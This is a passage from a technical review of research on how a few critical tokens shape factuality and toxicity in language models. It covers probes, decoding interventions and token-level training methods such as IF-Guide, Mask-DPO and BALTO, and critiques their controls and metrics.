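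Obeso and colleagues are more optimistic, because their probes detected wrong answers to mathematics problems despite being trained only on entities. Probes trained on long responses worked well on short answers, but those trained on short answers did poorly on long responses. A probe attached to one model could also find hallucinations in text written by another, so at least some of what it detects must be available to a model that reads the text without having written it.

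The two results are hard to compare because Obeso and colleagues used more varied training data and a model about ten times larger, and either could have helped their probes generalize. Both studies predate 2026, so neither settles how well such probes work on current models. Until someone tests the same probes on both sets of tasks, it seems safest to treat a truth signal as specific to the kinds of text researchers have tested it on.

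### An encoder that finds the answer

The clearest match between internal weighting and a short factual answer comes from the program that Hoche and colleagues trained to compare answers. It is an encoder, which turns an answer and its question into a single vector, and it gives each token a weight proportional to the length of that token's own vector:

weight of token *t* = ‖*h*ₜ‖ ÷ (‖*h*₁‖ + … + ‖*h*ₙ‖).

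The encoder learned only from whole answers to the same questions, some right and some wrong, with no labels for which tokens mattered. When the wrong answers came from other questions instead, the average AUC for detecting unreliable answers fell from 0.76 to 0.71.

Hoche and colleagues then checked where the largest weight fell in Mistral 7B's answers to TriviaQA questions. In 167 of 232 cases, or 72 per cent, it fell inside the correct answer, compared with 3.9 per cent for a token picked at random. The gap is large, but a random token is a weak baseline because so many tokens are words like "the" and "of", and a randomly chosen name or number would have hit the answer more often. They also selected the 232 cases from a pool of 1,000, keeping only correct responses that contained exactly one accepted form of the answer. A single critical span is easiest to find in such responses, and the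 test includes no wrong answers.

A large weight doesn't prove influence, but the researchers also ran the trained encoder on their 1,000 pairs of answers that differed only in the key fact. Training had lowered the average similarity within pairs from 0.91 to 0.45. The researchers treat two answers as equivalent when their similarity is above 0.5, so after training, changing a few words was enough, on average, to change the verdict.

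That verdict depends only on whether two answers agree, not on whether either is true. The encoder scored the similarity of two differently worded sentences naming Paris as the capital of France at 0.975, and of two wrongly naming Madrid at 0.980. It can identify the word that determines the answer without detecting that the word is wrong.

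## Changing only selected tokens in training and generation

If a few tokens decide whether an output is judged factual or harmful, changing how a model handles only those tokens should be enough to change the judgment. Some researchers have tried this by intervening while a model generates text, and others by changing what it learns from its training text. Both approaches test the claim less directly than editing a finished text does, because the rest of the text changes too.

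### Banning words while a model writes

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, tried banning a list of words. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, split each in half, and had GPT-2 write 25 continuations of the first half, each up to 20 tokens long. Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity, and the researchers counted how often at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or higher.

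The word filter set the probability of every word on a list of profanity and slurs to zero. A gentler method, vocabulary shift, adjusted the score of every token before the model chose the next one:

new score = old score + β(*W* · *t*),

where *W* holds the token's learned associations with toxic and non-toxic text, *t* specifies the non-toxic style, and β, set to 3, controls the strength of the push. For comparison, the researchers also trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web pages, and tried PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal vectors as it writes.

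| Method | Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Other prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48% |
| Word filter | 81% | 43% |
| Vocabulary shift | 80% | 39% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% |
| PPLM | 49% | 17% |

The filtered model couldn't write any listed word, yet it still produced text that Perspective API labelled toxic for four in five of the toxic prompts. So text doesn't need a listed word to get a toxic label, at least from this classifier. The classifier does make mistakes. Gehman and colleagues rated 100 of GPT-2's continuations themselves and agreed with it on 80 per cent.

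Counting a prompt as a failure after one toxic continuation in 25 makes every method look weak. If all the toxic prompts were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, the 88 per cent would correspond to about 8.1 per cent of single continuations being toxic, and the 81 per cent to about 6.4 per cent. The filter would then have prevented about a fifth of the toxic continuations, which is still a poor result for a method based on the idea that a few words decide the label. PPLM is slow, so the researchers sampled only 10 continuations per prompt, and some of its advantage probably comes from having fewer chances to fail.

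### The cost for minority dialects

The more effective methods have a side effect, which Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) describe in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied four of these methods to GPT-2 Medium: further training on non-toxic text, PPLM, GeDi (which combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text), and an output filter that keeps the least toxic of 10 continuations. They didn't test a word list.

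The researchers measured perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity on these tweets should hardly change if a method affects only toxic language. PPLM roughly doubled perplexity for tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, but raised it by a factor of 4.3 for tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They also compared tweets in African-American English with versions of the same tweets in White-Aligned English. The original GPT-2 already had about three times the perplexity on the African-American English versions, and with GeDi at a high strength, the ratio was almost 400.

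Crowd workers then compared each detoxified model's continuations with those of the original GPT-2. Every method reduced toxicity, but the detoxified models tended to change the subject after prompts in African-American English. Workers chose GeDi's continuation as the one that stayed on topic only half as often after those prompts as after the others.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the toxicity data that all four methods depend on. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and words for minorities appear disproportionately in toxic examples, as Dixon and colleagues found with the word "gay". A method that suppresses the words that lead a judge to label text toxic will therefore also suppress harmless words that the judge mistakenly treats as toxic.

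### Penalising 2 per cent of the training text

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, choose tokens by their effect on the model instead of by their meaning. They give each token in the training text an influence score, an estimate of how much training on that token makes toxic completions more likely:

*S* = −(*g*_toxic − *g*_safe)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*.

Here *g*_toxic is the average direction of weight change that makes a set of toxic completions more probable, and *g*_safe is the corresponding direction for harmless completions. ∇*L* is the gradient of the training loss on the token, and *H*⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the loss curves in different directions. Without *g*_safe, documents full of ordinary tokens such as punctuation and "the" often scored high.

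The researchers keep tokens whose scores are in the top 1 per cent, start with the documents that contain the most and strongest of them, and add one neighbouring token on each side. They stop once they have selected 2 per cent of all the training text. The model then trains on

loss = −Σ log *p*(other tokens) + λ Σ log *p*(selected tokens),

with λ = 1, so it learns to predict the other tokens as usual and to give the selected ones a low probability.

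They trained several small models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations from Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, was toxic. The first column gives results from the Detoxify classifier, and the second gives results from a classifier trained to recognise implicit toxicity.

| Method | Toxic, Detoxify | Toxic, implicit classifier | Perplexity |
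|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 56% | 18.7 |
| Removing training passages with a listed word | 45% | 46% | 18.5 |
| Removing training passages that Detoxify flags | 36% | 41% | 18.6 |
| DPO | 43% | 41% | 19.1 |
| RAD, which uses a reward model during writing | 14% | 28% | – |
| IF-Guide | 7% | 23% | 22.2 |

IF-Guide worked much better than removing every passage that contained a listed word, so a model evidently also learns toxicity from tokens that aren't on such lists. The advantage is smaller with the second classifier. Detoxify was also used to pick the toxic examples for calculating the influence scores, which probably makes IF-Guide look better in the first column than it is.

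Tests on the smaller Pythia-410M show more clearly how much the selected tokens contribute to toxicity. Without treatment, the model's toxicity rate was 58 per cent. When the researchers set λ to 0, so that the model was trained neither to produce the selected tokens nor to avoid them, the rate was 26 per cent. With the penalty, it was about 9 per cent. Ignoring one token in 50 therefore removed more than half of the toxicity on this measure, which is strong evidence that the model learns toxicity mostly from a small share of tokens. However, the main comparisons don't include a run that penalises a random 2 per cent of tokens.

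Selecting only the influential tokens, without their neighbours, was much less effective. The rate was 43 per cent, about the same as after removing passages with listed words. Coalson and colleagues explain that toxicity usually spans several words. But the rate rose back to 45 per cent when two neighbours on each side were included instead of one, which that explanation doesn't predict. They suggest that the wider window takes in too much harmless text. The method seems to be sensitive to how many neighbours are included.

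The penalty also made Pythia-1B worse at predicting ordinary text than an untreated model less than half its size, which had a perplexity of 20.8. Applying the method to a model after its main training did less damage, raising perplexity by at most 6.5 per cent. These tests used only passages that Detoxify scored below 0.25, so they would miss any decline in predicting harmless dialect that Detoxify misclassifies as abuse, the kind of damage that Xu and colleagues found.

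### Handing critical tokens to another model

For factual answers, Jin and colleagues wanted to combine the strengths of the pretrained version of a model, which has only learned to predict text, and the chat version, which has been trained further to follow instructions. That further training can damage the model's recall of facts. On TriviaQA, the pretrained Llama 2 70B scored 91.4 per cent with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token. The chat version scored 83.3 per cent with greedy decoding and 82.5 per cent with sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

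To train a model to choose which tokens to hand over, the researchers had Llama 2 70B Chat write five questions about each of many Wikipedia articles, answer them, and list the critical tokens in each answer. They did not check whether the answers were true, because their definition counts a date as critical whether it is right or wrong. This produced 131,180 training examples, with about 11 per cent of the labels marking a token as critical. They then trained a Llama 2 13B model on these examples, and it reached 83.1 per cent accuracy and an F1 of 80.4 for the critical tokens.

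The 83 per cent accuracy is hard to interpret. If 11 per cent of the test tokens had been critical, a classifier that always output "No" would have been right 89 per cent of the time. The two reported figures can both be correct only if at least 35 per cent of the test tokens were critical, so the test set can't have had the same proportion of critical tokens as the full dataset. Jin and colleagues don't explain the difference. The accuracy also measures agreement with another language model's labels, which no person checked.

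The decoding method writes an answer one token at a time:

1. The chat model samples a token.
2. The classifier reads the question, the answer so far and the new token, and decides whether the token is critical.
3. If it isn't, the token stays.
4. If it is, the pretrained model replaces it with the token that it considers most probable at that point.
5. All three models add the chosen token to their text, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

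The rule for the next token *w* is therefore

*w* = argmax *p*_pretrained(*w*) if the classifier answers "Yes", and *w* ~ *p*_chat(*w*) if it answers "No".

One of the paper's examples is a question about which artist married Jane Asher in 1981 and had three children with her. The chat model named Paul McCartney with both sampling and greedy decoding. With the new method, the answer was almost word for word the same as the greedy one but ended with the correct name, Gerald Scarfe. The theory of critical tokens predicts that such a small change can correct an answer.

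### Separating the model from the decoding rule

At each critical token, the method changes both the model that chooses the token and the rule for choosing it. Jin and colleagues tested several other versions that help separate the effects of these two changes. Two versions act at "uncertain" tokens, where the chat model spreads its probability over many options. Jin and colleagues set the threshold so that about 10 per cent of tokens qualify. Another version averages the two models' probabilities at critical tokens and chooses the token with the highest average. The table shows the percentage of responses that contain an accepted answer, for two sizes of Llama 2.

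| Method | 70B, TriviaQA | 70B, Natural Questions | 7B, TriviaQA | 7B, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, sampling | 82.5 | 46.4 | 66.7 | 35.3 |
| Chat model, greedy | 83.3 | 46.7 | 69.7 | 36.3 |
| Chat model, greedy only at uncertain tokens | 84.0 | 46.3 | 66.8 | 33.9 |
| Pretrained model at uncertain tokens | 85.5 | 48.6 | 71.1 | 37.2 |
| Average of both models at critical tokens | 86.7 | 49.5 | 71.1 | 35.6 |
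| Pretrained model at critical tokens | 88.0 | 51.9 | 72.4 | 36.5 |
| Pretrained model, greedy throughout | 91.4 | 52.7 | 76.8 | 38.3 |

For the 70B model on TriviaQA, the method gained 5.5 points over sampling. Making the chat model greedy at uncertain tokens accounts for 1.5 points, and letting the pretrained model choose those tokens adds another 1.5. Choosing positions with the critical-token classifier instead of the uncertainty threshold adds the last 2.5. On Natural Questions, greedy decoding adds nothing, using the pretrained model adds 2.4 points, and choosing positions with the classifier adds 3.3. The gain therefore comes mainly from the pretrained model's knowledge and from where the method uses it.

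This breakdown depends on one reading of an unclear passage. The paper mentions both the classifier and the uncertainty threshold as the trigger for the version in the third row. If the classifier was the trigger, the change of model accounts for 4.0 points on TriviaQA and 5.7 on Natural Questions. The greedy rule contributes little under either reading.

The classifier doesn't always beat a simple uncertainty threshold. For the 7B model on Natural Questions, the threshold scored 0.7 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. On the same test, the classifier-based method beat ordinary greedy decoding by only 0.2 points.

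The experiment had no control in which the pretrained Llama models wrote a random tenth of the tokens. That might also have helped, since these models did best when they wrote everything, but probably not nearly as much. In another experiment, Llama 2 7B Chat wrote the answers and the pretrained 70B model supplied the critical tokens. The score on TriviaQA rose from 66.7 to 80.4 per cent, close to the 82.5 per cent that the 70B chat model reached by sampling every token itself. So a small model can write most of an answer with little loss of accuracy if a large one supplies the names and numbers.

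The Mistral 7B results also suggest that the combination matters. The pretrained and chat versions together scored 47.3 per cent on Natural Questions, compared with 35.3 for the pretrained version alone and 41.9 for the chat version alone. Jin and colleagues think that the pretrained model had trouble with a prompt written for Llama, and that the chat model's text helped it stay on task.

### What the score can detect

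Much of what these question-answering scores seem to show is built into the scoring method. The program only checks whether the response contains an accepted answer, so the tokens that spell out that answer are bound to affect the score most. A response that named Gerald Scarfe but gave the wrong year for his wedding would still count as correct.

Biographies are a better test, because FActScore checks every claim. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 58.0 with sampling, 63.9 with the critical-token method and 63.8 with greedy decoding, which always chooses the model's most probable token. So on the only test that covers the whole text, adding a second model and a trained classifier brought no improvement over greedy decoding. The scores cover only responses that contained a biography, but the method and greedy decoding produced these at similar rates (38.2 and 37.5 per cent), so a difference in refusals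 doesn't explain the similar scores.

This result still gives the claim some support. The method sampled most tokens at random yet matched the accuracy of a model that never samples, which suggests that randomness reduces accuracy mainly at a small share of positions. It also kept the variety of sampled text. When the researchers generated 100 biographies for each of 15 people, the texts were no more alike than those from ordinary sampling. They didn't test the greedy-only or uncertainty versions on biographies, so we can't tell whether the pretrained model contributed anything there.

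Replacing a token also changes the text that follows. In the sampled answer about Jane Asher, the chat model named McCartney in its first sentence and then invented a daughter, Beatrice, and two sons, Sean and James. If the pretrained model had replaced the name there, the chat model would have gone on to write about a different family.

Jin and colleagues didn't compare the effect of replacing critical tokens in finished answers with the effect of replacing other tokens, so their results don't directly measure how much critical tokens influence a factuality label.

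The method takes a lot of computation because the classifier has to read every token. If the classifier and both versions of the model have 13 billion parameters, writing an answer takes more than twice as much computation as usual. Jin and colleagues also point out that their approach would need a careful redesign to be useful if newer chat models remember facts as well as their pretrained versions do. Their results are for models released in 2023.

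### Training on the true and false parts of an answer

Later researchers have used selected parts of answers to train models instead. Ordinary DPO gives every token of a response the same weight, although a preferred response may contain false sentences and a rejected one true sentences. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, leave those sentences out of the calculation:

margin = β × (sum of *a* over true sentences in the preferred response − sum of *a* over false sentences in the rejected response),

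where *a* is, as before, the change in a token's log probability since the start of training. A program called ANAH-v2 decides which sentences are true. The method works on whole sentences, so it can't show that single tokens matter, but it does test whether the rest of a response gets in the way.

Masking selected sentences during training seems to make a model's answers more factual. After training on 8,046 questions this way, Llama 3.1 8B went from 49.2 to 77.5 per cent true sentences, while ordinary DPO reached 68.4. However, ANAH-v2 provided the training labels and also scored the answers, which favours the masked method. When FActScore rated the same answers, the advantage over DPO shrank from 9.1 points to 2.1. The researchers don't compare their mask with one that drops the same number of sentences at random.

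On biographies, which weren't in the training data, the FActScore rose from 30.3 to 39.4. The model became more accurate largely by writing less. False claims per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but true ones also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2.

In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) train on individual tokens. They first measured how concentrated false content is in answers to financial questions, where the model should rely on a supplied document. On average, Qwen3-8B hallucinated only 2.77 per cent of the tokens in an answer. But 94.7 per cent of groups of eight answers to the same question included at least one answer with a hallucination.

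They start from GRPO, a training method in which a model writes several answers to a question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. In GRPO every token in an answer gets the same credit or blame. In BALTO, a larger language model extracts the claims, checks them against the document, and marks the smallest part of each false claim that makes it false. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", for instance, it might mark only "11.4%". Each token then gets a credit of

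- −1 if it makes a claim false,
- *N*⁻/*N*⁺ if it belongs to a supported claim,
- 0 otherwise,

where *N*⁻ and *N*⁺ are the numbers of tokens in the first two groups. If an answer has 4 wrong tokens and 80 supported ones, each supported token gets 0.05, so that the rewards and penalties add up to zero.

The researchers also tried penalising different tokens or making some of the labels wrong. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on the financial questions. "Informative" measures how well the answers preserve the information in the untrained model's answers.

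| Training | Answers without hallucinations | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | – |
| GRPO, rewarding the share of correct claims | 91.7% | 51.1% |
| BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% |
| Penalty for wrong tokens, no reward for supported ones | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| Penalty for every token of a false claim | 82.4% | 46.8% |
| BALTO, missing 20% of wrong tokens | 87.5% | 55.7% |
| BALTO, mislabelling 20% of supported tokens as wrong | 76.5% | 43.4% |

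The method in the fourth row is the most direct test of whether acting on the wrong tokens alone is enough. It more than doubled the share of answers without hallucinations, but did worse than GRPO, which doesn't locate errors. Locating the wrong tokens helped only when training also rewarded the supported text around them. Penalising whole false claims was still worse than penalising just the wrong part, so the exact location of an error matters.

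Even the full method beat GRPO by less than a point on hallucinations here, though its answers kept more information. On RAGTruth the gain was larger, from 92.0 to 98.4 per cent, but its answers kept slightly less information.

None of the main experiments penalises an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. The last row comes closest, since it adds randomly chosen correct tokens to the penalised ones. Li and colleagues conclude that mislabelling supported tokens does more harm than missing wrong ones, but the two rows can't show which mistake is worse because they differ greatly in how many labels are incorrect. Wrong tokens are so rare that 20 per cent of them is a tiny number, while 20 per cent of the supported tokens is probably several times as many as all the wrong ones. Perhaps more surprisingly, training with so many incorrect penalties still raised the share of answers without hallucinations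 from 34.6 to 76.5 per cent.

### A signal from inside the model

Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, return to intervening while a model writes, without a second model or a list of word types. They switch off the feed-forward blocks in a group of neighbouring layers and measure how much less probable each candidate token becomes:

δ = log *p*(token, full model) − log *p*(token, layers switched off).

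In Llama 3.1 8B, layers 12 to 18 mattered most for factual answers. The signal δ was high for names, numbers and answers, and near zero for function words. This pattern matches Jin and colleagues' list well, even though the researchers here hadn't trained anything to find those word types. False tokens produced unusually high δ values more often than true tokens did.

Their decoding method, DESCAPE, therefore treats a moderate signal as a good sign and a very high one as a warning:

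score = log *p*(token) − 0.5 × max(0, δ − 3) + bonus,

where the bonus is 0.3 if δ is between 0.5 and 3, and zero otherwise. The method keeps the five best partial answers as it goes along, a procedure known as beam search. To save time, a small network estimates δ without switching off any layers.

On biographies, Llama's FActScore rose from 47.1 to 67.2, by far the largest improvement in the study. Mistral's rose only from 47.0 to 47.9 and Qwen2.5's from 40.7 to 40.8, and ordinary beam search did slightly better for both. Results on short questions were mixed. On Natural Questions, the share of Llama's answers that exactly matched the expected answer fell from 10.1 to 1.8 per cent, which the researchers attributed partly to longer answers.

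Most of Llama's gain on biographies may not come from the signal either. In a test on 100 examples, the same decoding program scored 57.8 with the penalty and bonus turned off, and 61.6 with both turned on. If that 3.8-point difference is typical, something else in the program accounts for most of the 20-point improvement. Ryu and colleagues also tried using the true signal instead of the estimate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The estimate gave better combined scores for truth and informativeness in all three models. With the true signal, the share of truthful answers from Mistral fell from 66.3 to 60.2 per cent. Because the estimate worked better than the signal it estimates, there is reason to doubt that the signal makes the method work. A comparison with a random or shuffled signal would help settle this, but the main experiments don't include one.

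### Tokens that are useful for learning

All these training methods look for tokens that make a text toxic or false. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) selects tokens without using the label. It starts from SimPO, a variant of DPO that compares the average log probability of a preferred and a rejected response, and counts only the tokens to which the model gives less than its average probability for that response. These are about 40 per cent of tokens at the start of training and 45 to 49 per cent at the end, many more than a few critical tokens.

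The reason for choosing improbable tokens is that they tend to change the model more. The gradient that training uses is

∇ log *p* = ∇*p* ÷ *p*,

so a small *p* in the denominator usually makes the update larger. A token that the model already expects leaves it little to learn.

The study includes a random control, which most of the factuality studies lack. The table shows each trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length.

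| Tokens used in training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All (SimPO) | 27.1% | 27.0% |
| The less probable ones (ConfPO) | 28.9% | 28.3% |
| The same share, chosen at random | 23.3% | 24.0% |

Training on a random selection of tokens was worse than training on all of them, so the benefit doesn't come simply from using fewer tokens. This control is fairer than the one in Saini and colleagues' study of frequent words, where the random selection removed far less text. The gains over SimPO are modest, though. With versions of the models that already followed instructions, the gain was 2.1 points for Mistral and 0.3 for Llama. The researchers also tuned two training settings separately for ConfPO but used the published settings for SimPO.

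Tokens can contain enough information to predict a label without being useful for training. In a further experiment, Yoon and colleagues trained one model only on the tokens to which it assigned the highest probability. Using those tokens alone, it learned to distinguish preferred from rejected responses in the training data about as well as the other models did, but its answers didn't improve and sometimes got worse.

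A token can also decide whether an answer is true even if the model learns very little from it. In the researchers' example, a model has to sort some numbers and writes "22" as two tokens. The first "2" is uncertain, but the second is easy to predict once the first is there. ConfPO may therefore train only on the first, even though changing either digit would make the answer wrong.
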